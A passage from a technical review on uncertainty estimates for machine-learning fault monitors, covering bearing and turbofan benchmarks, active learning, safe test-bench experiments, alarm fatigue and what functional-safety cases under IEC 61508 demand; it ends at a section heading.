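Paplhám and colleagues reply that a high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates may be accurate. If a network makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous images, the true aleatoric and epistemic parts rise together, and good estimates should too. On CIFAR-10H, the true parts had a correlation of 0.87. At least on that dataset, correlation is therefore a weak test of whether a method separates the two. The ImageNet result may still hold, because the true correlation there could be much lower.

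The better test is whether two estimates lead to better decisions than one. On most of the datasets, true risk and regret ranked the images so similarly that a single score was nearly optimal, so the test could not show whether separate estimates would help. The exceptions were two sets of photographs, one of pigs and one of trees. On those, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came closer to the optimum than its best single score by a median across methods of only 4% for pigs and 9% for trees. Current methods therefore do poorly at separating the two even where separation should help, though this conclusion rests on only two datasets.

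Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022), in *Looking at the posterior*, found that the relation between uncertainty and accuracy also depends on the network. They trained ensembles of three architectures on digits and greyscale photographs, then added black or white pixels to the test images. On the photographs, a simple fully connected network's accuracy varied mainly with its total uncertainty. A convolutional network's accuracy varied about equally with total and epistemic uncertainty. An attention-based network was more accurate when its epistemic uncertainty was lower, but at a given level of epistemic uncertainty, it was not more accurate when its total uncertainty was lower. So an operator who replaces the network has to refit the abstention threshold.

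More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although it is usually defined as the part that more data can reduce. Suppose a plant runs its gearboxes only at low load, and two hypotheses make the same predictions at low load but opposite ones at high load. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the mutual information for a high-load record here stays at 0.693 nats however many low-load records the plant collects. A single label at high load reduces it to zero. An operator who sees high epistemic uncertainty should therefore ask which data would reduce it, since another year of the same records may not help. Young also shows that, depending on how the networks train, disagreement within an ensemble can vanish while this uncertainty remains, or can reflect only the scale of the random starting weights.

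### Uncertainty wrappers

One way around these problems is to estimate the chance that the network is wrong with a separate component that leaves the network unchanged. Kläs and Sembach (2019) proposed this component, called a wrapper, in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*.

For a gearbox monitor, an engineer would list conditions that might affect its accuracy, such as load, temperature and sensor noise. A decision tree then uses these conditions to divide held-out labelled records into groups with different error rates. For each group, the wrapper stores an upper bound on the error rate, adjusted for the group's size. In service, it reports the bound for the group that matches the current conditions. A second part of the wrapper estimates the chance that the conditions lie outside the intended scope.

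If the network made no errors on a group of 1,000 records, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for that group is about 0.3%. With 200 records, the bound is about 1.5%. A group needs about 750 records without an error to get below the 0.4% threshold. A 0.1% chance of being out of scope would raise a bound of 0.3% to about 0.4%.

The design helps an engineer justify a decision because the bound comes from counted errors instead of a prior over weights, and anyone can read the conditions that led to it. But the bound is only an average for the group, so it can't distinguish a gearbox with a cracked tooth from a healthy one at the same load and temperature. The scope check also covers only the conditions the engineer thought to include.

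### How people respond to alarms and displayed uncertainty

A threshold that minimises expected cost can produce alarms that people learn to ignore. Of the alarms raised at a fault probability of 0.4%, 249 in every 250 come from healthy gearboxes. Each stop is worth its cost on average, but nearly all of them look like mistakes to the people in the control room.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as the share that were genuine. If only 0.4% of alarms were genuine, operators who behaved this way would ignore almost all of them, including the one for the real fault. The study used a laboratory task without a €500,000 gearbox at stake, so its numbers may not apply directly to these operators.

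Alarms can also arrive faster than operators can handle them. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. A monitor that sends operators a request for help on every uncertain record could add to such an overload, because one unusual event can make many consecutive records uncertain. Grouping those records into a single request would help.

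Displaying a model's uncertainty can improve people's decisions. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with a neural-network aid for detecting ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its current confidence. The second group had fewer icing-related stalls and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. The result is encouraging because the pilots were experienced and had to act quickly, but it comes from one simulator and one kind of emergency.

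In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing people the model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but did not by itself make their final decisions more accurate. People also need knowledge that the model lacks, or they will make mistakes on the same cases as the model.

For the gearbox, this means measuring the specialist's accuracy on the records the monitor hands over, which are likely to be harder than average. If the specialist recognises only six in ten faults in these records, the range in which a review is the cheapest option shrinks from 0.07–3.3% to about 0.1–0.8%.

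## Results from machine monitoring, structures and test rigs

### Faults missing from the training data

Researchers can test whether a monitor detects unfamiliar faults by leaving one kind of fault out of the training data and then giving it to the trained network. Zhou, Droguett and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications*, using the University of Ottawa's vibration recordings of bearings. A bearing's balls run between two rings, called races. The recordings cover healthy bearings and bearings with a defect on the inner race, the outer race, a ball, or all three. The team left out the ball defects and trained a Bayesian convolutional network on 45,934 labelled examples of the other four conditions, each about five milliseconds long.

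The network processes each new example 100 times with different weights, and the example goes to an expert if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The team used a risk–coverage curve to set the threshold so that the network would misclassify no more than 3% of the familiar examples not sent to an expert. An operator could set the threshold the same way, because the curve requires no examples of the unknown fault.

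Zhou and colleagues measured detection as the probability that a random unfamiliar example gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. With predictive entropy as the uncertainty score, detection was 99.9% for random noise and 89.5% for ball defects. The ball-defect figure matters more to an operator because a new fault in a plant will look more like a ball defect than like random noise.

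The best uncertainty score depended on the type of problem, which an operator can't know in advance when choosing a score. Entropy was the best of four scores for ball defects, but the worst for three of the four simulated sensor faults. For a sensor that exaggerates its readings, entropy reached 82.3%, while the range of the class probabilities across passes reached 90.7%.

This benchmark is probably easier than monitoring a real plant. The "unknown" ball defect was also part of the combined defect, which the network had trained on. Each condition had only 12 ten-second recordings, and the team cut them into short examples before dividing these between training and testing, so the test examples of known conditions closely resembled the training ones. The comparison with an ordinary network consists only of single examples, including a ball defect that the ordinary network classified as healthy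 with high confidence, so it can't show how often the Bayesian network does better.

### Three kinds of network on one bearing rig

Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery*, compared several methods on the most widely used bearing benchmark, from a test rig with a two-horsepower motor at Case Western Reserve University. The benchmark has six conditions, one healthy and five faulty. The team left out each condition in turn and trained on about 9,200 labelled bursts of vibration from the other five.

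The models tested were a dropout network, a Bayesian network with a distribution over the weights of its fully connected layers, and two ensembles of four networks each. One ensemble used four networks of the same architecture, and the other used two networks of each of two architectures. A burst counted as untrustworthy if its entropy was an outlier compared with familiar validation data.

| Condition left out of training | Dropout | Bayesian network | Identical ensemble | Mixed ensemble |
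|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 41.4% | 41.0% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Inner race fault | 81.4% | 98.0% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| Ball fault | 54.9% | 47.0% | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Outer race fault, centred | 80.1% | 65.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Outer race fault, orthogonal | 81.8% | 74.6% | 77.2% | 100% |
| Outer race fault, opposite | 88.6% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Average share flagged | 71.4% | 70.4% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
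| Familiar bursts flagged by mistake | 9.0% | 14.9% | 14.6% | 10.3% |

The ensembles detected far more unseen conditions than the other two methods. The Bayesian network missed more than half of the ball faults and raised the most false alarms. The ensembles' result fits the image benchmarks, in which they were usually hard to beat. But the methods used different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the approximate posterior.

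At a false-alarm rate of 10.3%, a monitor in service that scores one record a minute would send about 148 healthy or familiar records a day to a specialist who has time for 20. If one record in 1,000 came from a new fault, only about one flagged record in 107 would come from a new fault.

Jalayer and colleagues also tried a less cautious threshold, which reduced the mixed ensemble's false alarms to 1.8%, and the ensemble still detected 89.1% of the unseen conditions. But they chose that threshold using validation data that included the left-out condition, which an operator cannot do for a fault that nobody has recorded.

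Even the 10.3% may be too low. The team cut each recording into bursts of 512 readings, starting a new burst every 200 readings, and then randomly assigned 70% of the bursts to the training set. As a result, about 91% of the test bursts share 312 readings with at least one training burst. A network is likely to be more confident about these bursts than about vibration recorded from the same machine a month later.

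In a separate test, the team added four kinds of noise to a fifth of the validation and test bursts and measured the share of noisy bursts each method flagged. When the noise was about three times as powerful as the signal, the mixed ensemble flagged 87–100%, the Bayesian network 74–85% and dropout 73–75%. When it was about a third as powerful, the mixed ensemble flagged 48–59% and the other two between 18% and 38%. The Bayesian network and dropout flagged about 10% of clean bursts, so the weaker noise sometimes raised their rates only slightly. This may be acceptable, because a slightly noisy burst doesn't need to be flagged if the network still diagnoses it correctly.

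The ensembles took more than twice as long to train as the other methods but less than half as long to make predictions, because each ensemble needed four passes per burst instead of ten. For a monitor that runs all day, the faster predictions remove one of the usual reasons for preferring dropout.

### Labels from a milling machine

The labels already existed in both bearing experiments. In *Towards an Active Learning Approach to Tool Condition Monitoring*, Martínez-Arellano and Ratchev tried to reduce the number of labels needed to monitor a cutting tool. At the University of Nottingham, they ran a 6-millimetre milling cutter over a block of mild steel until the cutter wore out, and recorded the cutting forces in three directions. After every half layer of steel, they stopped the machine and measured the wear under a microscope. They used these measurements to define four stages of wear,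 from break-in to failure.

They converted the force signals to images and trained a dropout network on 100 of them, 25 from each stage, with another 200 for validation. In each round, the algorithm picked the 100 images with the highest entropy from a pool of 600, and the network trained again on the larger set. The baseline, an ordinary network with the same architecture, had reached 78% accuracy with 1,000 images.

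Martínez-Arellano and Ratchev report similar accuracy with far fewer images, and better results from selecting images by entropy than from selecting them at random. But accuracy on the test images fell in the third round, perhaps because the algorithm had picked noisy images. Martínez-Arellano and Ratchev describe the results as preliminary, and the experiment used one cutter and ran each selection method once.

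Counting images also overstates the saving. Every image from the same layer of steel has the same label, and each layer provided 4,800 images. The slow step is stopping the machine to use the microscope, so reducing the training set from 1,000 images to 400 might not save any stops if those 400 still come from every layer. To save time in a workshop, the algorithm would have to predict during cutting whether the next stop is worth making.

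### Late and missing maintenance records

Many plants would rather take labels from their maintenance records than pay for new inspections. *Applications of Active Learning in Predictive Maintenance* (Jun, Zaman and Chan, 2023) describes why these records make poor labels. People often record a fault well after it began. They may record nothing if the machine keeps running, and some descriptions are too vague or misleading to use. If a gearbox fault begins on Monday and a technician records it on Friday, four days of readings taken once a minute (5,760 readings) will be labelled healthy in the training data.

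The team tested active learning on data from an aircraft engine's lubrication system, with 13 sensors, five kinds of failure and about 12,000 records. None of the models was Bayesian or a deep network. They were mostly decision trees or groups of trees, which started from 30 random labels and chose the rest. One strategy picked the records with the least confident predictions, and the other picked those with the smallest gap between the two most probable classes. These are the accuracies with 60 labels:

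| Model | Random | Least confident | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.5% | 94.3% | 86.9% |
| Random forest | 84.4% | 92.7% | 86.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 87.4% | 88.6% | 62.2% |
| Decision tree | 84.4% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 60.3% | 58.0% | 58.0% |

Choosing the least confident predictions helped XGBoost and the random forest considerably, but it made the single decision tree much worse. An operator would therefore need to choose the model and the selection strategy together.

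The exact percentages are not very reliable. Jun and colleagues report testing on 30 records, but a score of 94.3% is impossible with that number, since 28 correct answers give 93.3% and 29 give 96.7%. Their data contained nearly as many records of each failure as of normal running, which no well-maintained plant would produce. They also assumed that every requested label was prompt and correct, so they did not test active learning on the poor records that the paper describes.

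### How long an engine has left

Diagnosis identifies a machine's present condition, while prognostics estimates its remaining useful life, the time or number of cycles until it fails. Remaining useful life is harder to learn because each complete training example requires a machine to run until failure. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* gives this as one reason uncertainty estimates matter more in prognostics than in design. Prognostic models also have to extrapolate to new operating conditions more often than design models do, and mistakes in maintenance can be more serious than mistakes in design.

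*A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (Basora, Viens and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods on simulated aircraft engines. NASA's simulator had run 54 engines to failure under flight conditions recorded from a commercial jet. The team used 33 engines for training and validation, which gave about 238,000 five-minute training windows, and 21 for testing. All six methods used the same network design.

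The simplest baseline was a single network that predicts both the remaining life and the noise level of that prediction, with no distribution over its weights. Of the three methods that used variational inference, the local reparameterization and Flipout versions reduce the noise in mean-field training, and the radial version draws the weights differently. In this table, lower is better for every column except the stated standard deviation, which should match the actual errors.

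| Method | Typical error (flights) | Log score | Calibration error | Stated standard deviation (flights) | Training time per run (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 8.16 | 2.37 | 0.063 | 10.7 | about 7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.47 | 2.40 | 0.071 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Single network with noise estimate | 8.28 | 2.52 | 0.049 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Radial variational inference | 8.62 | 3.18 | 0.051 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
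| Mean-field, local reparameterization | 8.55 | 4.55 | 0.076 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Mean-field, Flipout | 8.24 | 5.01 | 0.089 | 8.6 | 20.6 |

The methods were about equally accurate, and the single network had the lowest calibration error even though it did not model epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble and dropout were generally too cautious, while the two mean-field networks were overconfident. The log score penalises overconfidence more heavily, which partly explains why the cautious methods did best on it. Basora and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian networks did not clearly outperform the simpler alternatives.

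The most important result for safety comes from three test engines whose wear went beyond the range in the training data. Predictions for these engines had large errors, and their calibration was among the worst. Yet every method produced slightly lower uncertainty for them than for the other engines, so an operator who relied on high uncertainty as a warning would not have been alerted.

The same networks did predict higher uncertainty for engines with fan damage, which were difficult to predict but not outside the training range as a group. The typical error for that group was 11.4 flights, and the predicted standard deviation rose to 12.9. The networks had learned which familiar cases were difficult, but they did not detect unfamiliar wear. For the two engines the team examined in detail, most of the predicted uncertainty was aleatoric, so disagreement between weight settings contributed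 little to the total.

Towards the end of an engine's life, errors became smaller, but the Bayesian networks' calibration and log scores got much worse. Maintenance planners most need reliable uncertainty estimates at that point, and an average over the engine's whole life can hide the problem.

### Whether the intervals contain the true value

Basora's calibration error averages over many probability levels, so a planner cannot use it to find how often a 95% interval contains the true remaining life. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports this figure for an older and simpler NASA simulation, where its 95% intervals contained the true value in 93.5% to 95.2% of cases. That coverage is good, but the intervals come from learned aleatoric uncertainty and the simulation includes only standard cruise conditions, so the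 result is weak evidence of how the intervals would perform on an engine with a new kind of damage.

Coverage also gives equal weight to failures before and after the interval. If an engine outlasts its interval, the airline has wasted some useful life, but if it fails before the interval begins, people may be in danger. With 95% coverage, early failures account for one prediction in 40 if the misses are split evenly between the two ends, and one in 20 if they are all early. A planner should therefore check the lower limit separately.

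Outside prognostics, two studies from 2026 found that intervals without a conformal correction had poor coverage. *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) aimed for 80% coverage on several product-design datasets. Intervals from Monte Carlo dropout fell well short, while conformal methods reached the target on most datasets. One of these methods scaled each interval by dropout's uncertainty estimate, so engineers can still use an existing dropout network.

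However, a conformal correction can restore coverage and still leave intervals wider than necessary. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) predicted how much repeated stress a steel can withstand, with a coverage target of 90% and 50 random repetitions. Quantile regression, which predicts the two ends of the interval directly, covered only 76.5% of the true values. The correction raised this to 92.0%, but the average interval was then 200 megapascals wide. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 91.8% with intervals about half as wide, averaging 98 megapascals.

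*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) combines coverage and width in an interval score. Lower scores are better. If the true value falls inside the interval, the score is the interval's width. If it falls outside, the standard version adds 2/α times the distance to the nearer end, where α is 5% for a 95% interval. An interval 30 flights wide that misses by two flights would score 30 + 40 × 2 = 110, so narrow intervals score well only if they rarely miss.

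### Inspections that pay for themselves

Labelling data from a bridge or an offshore platform usually means sending someone to inspect it. Clarkson and colleagues point out that the decision to do so has to be made as the data arrive, because a label not requested at the time is lost. An inspector who visits a month later can't establish what condition the bridge was in when the data were recorded. Most of the methods in earlier sections assume a pool of records that an expert can label at any time, so they don't transfer directly to this problem.

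Aidan Hughes and colleagues developed risk-based active learning for this situation. A classifier estimates the probability of each state of the structure, and the algorithm calculates how much the owner would gain from knowing the true state before making the next decision. If C(a, y) is the cost of action a in state y, this gain is the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = min_a E_y[C(a, y)] − E_y[min_a C(a, y)]

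The first term is the expected cost of the best action without an inspection. The second is the expected cost if the owner learns the state before acting. Under the rule in *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022), the owner inspects whenever the EVPI exceeds the cost of an inspection. The inspection result informs the immediate decision and becomes a new training label.

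Suppose that leaving a damaged bridge open costs €2 million on average, closing it for repair costs €50,000, and an inspection costs €5,000. If p is the probability of damage, then

EVPI = min(2,000,000p, 50,000) − 50,000p

At p = 0.1%, the information is worth €1,950, so the owner should not pay for an inspection. At p = 2.5%, it is worth €48,750, the highest value for any p. At 50%, it falls to €25,000, because the owner would close the bridge anyway and an inspection could only show that the closure was unnecessary. Ranking by entropy would put the 50% case first, although an inspection is worth almost twice as much at 2.5%.

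The rule is simpler than the loss-driven method of Huang and colleagues because it counts only a label's benefit to the current decision and ignores any improvement in later predictions. It also assumes that the inspector always finds the true state, but the 2022 paper notes that an engineer can add a probability model of inspection errors.

Selecting inspections this way causes the sampling bias described earlier. The same paper reports that decisions can get worse in the later stages of learning, because the labelled records no longer represent the structure's normal behaviour. On recorded data from the Z24 bridge in Switzerland, this problem was much smaller for classifiers that model only the boundary between states than for those that model the full distribution of the data in each state. Both types are fairly simple statistical classifiers, not deep networks. The selection rule would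 work with any model that outputs probabilities but, like BALD, it misses a new kind of damage that the model classifies as healthy with high confidence.

Clarkson and colleagues extended the approach to numerical predictions with a hierarchical Bayesian model that shares information across a group of similar machines. They tested it on machining tools, predicting the roughness of the finished surface. A measurement from one tool also improved predictions for the others, and the method reduced expected costs with fewer inspections. Such a model suits a plant with half a dozen gearboxes better than a large neural network does, because each gearbox provides few labels.

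### Experiments that must not break the equipment

On a test bench, an engineer can create new data instead of waiting for it. Engineers have long used Gaussian processes to choose which computer simulations to run next. A bad choice of simulation wastes only computing time, but the most informative setting on a real engine may also destroy the engine.

Jens Schreiter and colleagues addressed this problem in 2015 with safe active learning. One Gaussian process models the quantity of interest, such as fuel consumption, and another identifies the safe settings. If f is the quantity of interest and g is a safety margin that must stay above zero, a simple version of the rule is

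choose x to maximise σ_f(x), subject to P(g(x) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here σ_f is the standard deviation of the prediction for f, and δ is the risk that the engineer accepts on each measurement. If the prediction for g is Gaussian with mean μ_g and standard deviation σ_g, the constraint becomes μ_g(x) − zσ_g(x) ≥ 0, where z is 2.33 for δ = 1%.

Suppose an engine's exhaust must stay below 900 °C. At one setting, the model predicts 860 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C, so the 99% upper limit is 883 °C and the algorithm can run the test. At another, the model also predicts 860 °C but with a standard deviation of 30 °C. The upper limit is then 930 °C, so the algorithm must avoid that setting for now. Measurements at nearby safe settings may reduce the standard deviation there to 10 °C, and the algorithm can then test it. The safe region thus grows outwards from settings the engineer already knows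 to be safe.

If each of 100 measurements carried an independent 1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation would be 63%. To keep the total below 1%, the engineer could set δ to 0.01%, which raises z to 3.72 and leaves fewer settings available. Schreiter and colleagues derived an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested their method on a pendulum-balancing task.

In 2018, Christoph Zimmer and colleagues extended safe active learning to systems that respond with a delay. An engine's temperature depends on its recent history as well as its present setting, so a setting that is safe after a slow approach may not be safe after a sudden change. Their algorithm plans the input path one short section at a time and requires each whole section to be safe with high probability. Later work from Bosch, including a 2022 paper by Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer, covers several related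 outputs at once.

All three methods use Gaussian processes. Replacing these with deep networks calls for caution because an overconfident model can break the engine, not just waste labels as in ordinary active learning. If the model gives a standard deviation of 10 °C instead of the correct 30 °C, a setting with a predicted temperature of 860 °C appears to have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of exceeding the limit, when the real chance is about 9%. In tests by Foong and colleagues, mean-field and dropout networks made errors at least this large between clusters of data.

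A Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates can also be wrong, because they depend on an assumption about how smoothly the temperature changes from one engine setting to the next. If the engine suddenly starts to knock, measurements at nearby settings may give no warning. The safety guarantee holds only if the model's assumptions are correct, so the test bench still needs an independent cut-off that stops the engine when the measured temperature gets too high.

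### From recordings to working plants

The results for bearings, cutters, engines and bridges come from recorded data, simulations and test rigs. They support using uncertainty to choose which data to label and to rank familiar cases by difficulty, though simpler methods often do as well as Bayesian networks. The evidence on unfamiliar conditions conflicts, since the ensembles detected most unseen bearing faults but every method missed the unfamiliar engine wear. None of these results shows whether a monitor in a working plant prevented failures or reduced unnecessary stops.

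In 2023, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* described the use of machine learning in high-stakes settings as still at an early stage, and noted that most benchmarks measure accuracy and rarely consider the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

Testing a monitor in service is slow because faults are rare. Suppose a company runs a monitor on a fleet of gearboxes that develops two faults a year. If the monitor detects all ten faults in the first five years, a uniform prior gives a 95% lower credible bound of only 76% on its detection rate. By then, the company may have replaced the sensors or retrained the network, in which case the earlier results would no longer describe the monitor in use.

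Acting on the predictions makes them harder to check. If the monitor predicts that a bearing will fail in 20 days and the operator replaces it the next morning, nobody can find out whether it would have lasted 60. The operator could run the monitor for a trial period without acting on its output and compare its predictions with what happens. But on a machine that could injure people, the existing inspections and alarms must stay in place during the trial, and they will often lead someone to stop the machine before the outcome is clear.

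## What a safety case needs from uncertainty estimates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a gearbox that could injure people, an assessor wants to know how often the protection will fail when someone depends on it. Most of the terms and numbers safety engineers use for this predate deep learning.

### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

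A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the example of a washing machine, where the hazards are the water and the rotating drum. The hazardous event occurs when someone opens the door while the machine is running. A safety function prevents such an event or brings the equipment to a safe state. On the gearbox, one safety function might cut the power when vibration passes a fixed limit, which requires a sensor, some logic and a switch to all work.

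Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on active systems. Its general standard is IEC 61508, first published in 1998, and the process, railway and machinery industries have related standards. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. If a function has to act less than once a year on average, the level limits its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. If it acts more often or runs continuously, the level limits its dangerous failures per hour.

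| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the risk. If the gearbox develops a dangerous fault once in ten years, and the company will accept one accident in 20,000 years, the safety function may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which falls in SIL 3. If a steel guard independently prevents nine accidents in ten, the function may fail on one demand in 200, which falls in SIL 2.

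A system needs more than a low failure probability to qualify for a SIL. Lundteigen notes that the calculated probabilities leave out some types of failure, so the higher levels also have stricter requirements for hardware, software development and working procedures. These requirements are partly meant to prevent systematic failures, which have a fixed cause in the design and persist until someone changes the design. A network that classifies cracked teeth as healthy has a systematic failure. It will miss every similar crack, and two identical backup copies will miss them too.

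### Calibration and failures per demand

A perfectly calibrated monitor can still miss far more faults than a safety target allows. Calibration measures how closely the monitor's stated probabilities match how often faults occur. A safety target limits the fraction of actual faults that the protection misses.

For example, a monitor could assess a million records, each from a different gearbox, of which 1,000 are faulty. It gives 1,800 records a 50% chance of a fault, and 900 of them are faulty. It gives the other 998,200 a chance of about 0.01%, and 100 of them are faulty. Both stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. With the 0.4% threshold for stopping, the operator stops the first 1,800 gearboxes and misses 100 of the 1,000 faults. That is one failure in ten demands, just outside SIL 1.

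The gap is wider for a function that runs continuously. If a network makes one decision per second and any wrong decision could cause an accident, it must make fewer than one error in 3.6 billion decisions to stay below one dangerous failure per million hours. A calibration error of one percentage point is 36 million times that rate.

Averages also hide the size of the worst errors. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that a model with a low average error is still unsafe if its losses have a heavy upper tail. Even a well-chosen measure has to hold in the plant as well as on the test data, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists linking dataset probabilities to the real environment as an open challenge for certification.

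### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

If a safety function fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To support a claim that p is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5% when p is exactly 1 in 10,000:

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

| Claim | Level it would reach | Failure-free trials needed |
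|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 29,956 |

If one failure occurs, the last number rises to about 47,400. For a function measured per hour, showing that it meets a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours. That is 342 years on one machine, or about three and a half years on a fleet of 100.

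Each trial of a gearbox monitor has to involve a fault, because healthy records do not test whether the monitor catches one. A fleet of 100 gearboxes, each developing one dangerous fault every ten years, would take 3,000 years to produce 30,000 faults. Engineers can instead damage gearboxes on a test rig, and testing 299 of them is at least conceivable. But the mix of faults on the rig has to match the mix in service. If cracked teeth account for 1% of real faults and the rig tests only worn bearings, a monitor could pass 30,000 trials and still miss every crack, failing on one demand in 100 in service.

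A Bayesian calculation does not remove the need for trials. With the uniform prior from the gear inspection, the number of trials required falls from 29,956 to 29,955. A prior of Beta(1, 29,956) would require no trials, but the engineer would then have to show where that much prior knowledge came from.

The posterior over a network's weights is even weaker evidence, because it is calculated on the assumption that one of the weight settings is right, which is what the assessor wants to check. After training on a few hundred records, a network can output an error probability of 1 in 22,000 that no test has confirmed.

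Engineers can justify a low failure probability for a conventional device without running 30,000 trials on it, because its parts are simple, its failure modes are known, and thousands of identical units have been in service for years. Suppose a switch develops a hidden dangerous failure once in a million hours, and a technician tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Each failure puts the switch out of action for about half a year on average, so its average probability of failure on demand is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.4%, which is in SIL 2. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for a network classifying an unfamiliar crack as healthy, and an annual test of the sensor and wiring would not find that failure.

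The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, the main international text on AI in safety functions, also bases the amount of testing on target failure rates and confidence intervals. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

### Rare, severe events and physical knowledge

DNV's researchers think the shortage of data comes with the subject. In its 2018 position paper, DNV repeats three difficulties from a paper of the same year by Christian Agrell and colleagues:

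- Severe consequences reduce the tolerance for wrong predictions.
- They usually come from rare events, for which data are scarce.
- Models flexible enough to fit complex data are often too opaque for people to find their mistakes.

The first two conflict. Each tenfold cut in the tolerable failure rate requires ten times as many trials, but the worst events have the fewest records.

DNV wants models to include physical knowledge, and gives the example of a car that rolled over. In 1997, a Swedish magazine found that the new Mercedes-Benz A-class could flip in a sudden swerve at fairly low speed. The company recalled the cars and suspended sales for three months. A simple calculation can flag this danger before anyone builds the car. In a turn of radius r, a car with half-width b and a centre of mass at height h tips at speed √(grb/h) and slides at √(μgr), where g is gravity and μ is the friction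 between tyre and road. With b = 0.7 m, h = 0.9 m, μ = 0.9 and r = 20 m, the car tips at about 44 km/h and would not slide until 48 km/h, so it rolls over. A network's training data might not include a swerve like that, even if it covered a million ordinary journeys.

A detailed simulation can take days, which is too slow for decisions made in service. DNV proposes running simulations in advance and training a fast model to predict their results. The algorithm that selects the simulations should choose a few across the whole operating range and many near the boundary where failures begin.

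The argument holds as far as the physics is known. DNV restricts it to problems where engineers have causal knowledge, at least in principle, and acknowledges that they may have missed some dangerous scenarios. It also describes the 2018 first flight of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket. The engineers relied on extensive computer models, but the core booster ran short of ignition fluid and missed its landing ship by 90 metres. The rocket had launched over the ocean, so a crash would hit only water whether or not the models were right.

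### Where uncertainty estimates fit

Uncertainty estimates are still useful in a safety case, most directly in a run-time monitor that hands control to a fallback when the network's uncertainty is high. TR 5469 describes monitors that check a network's inputs, outputs or internal state. It says that a Bayesian neural network derives an uncertainty measure explicitly, while dropout, ensembles and softmax outputs approximate one. It also mentions uncertainty wrappers, and warns that confidence needs careful calibration and that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence.

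The engineer has to specify which errors the monitor should detect, how they show up in service and what happens next. The engineer then has to establish how much the monitor reduces the failure probability. Suppose a network misses 1% of faults, and the engineer claims that its uncertainty estimates flag 90% of those misses, leaving 0.1%. Supporting the 90% figure takes 29 misses, all of them flagged. At a miss rate of 1%, the engineer would have to test about 2,900 faults to collect them. Testing the whole system directly would take 2,995, so the monitor may improve safety but hardly reduces the testing needed.

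Engineers can also use uncertainty estimates to set operating limits, such as the permitted loads, speeds and temperatures. If the network's uncertainty is high at medium load, the engineer can exclude it until there are more data. However, low uncertainty is a poor reason to include a condition. In the simulated aircraft engines, every method gave slightly lower uncertainty for engines with wear beyond the training range than for the other engines.

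Uncertainty estimates are easiest to justify as a guide to data collection, because a poor choice wastes money without weakening the final test. Nuclear Engineering International describes how digiLab, a British company that supplies probabilistic models to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, uses its models to choose which simulations of fusion plasma to run. The company says that tens of runs now give the understanding that used to take hundreds. It also uses the models to decide where to put sensors in a planned fusion plant, where replacing a sensor later may be impossible. These claims come from the supplier, and the article emphasises Gaussian processes rather than deep networks.

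### Why the monitor should not share the network's weights

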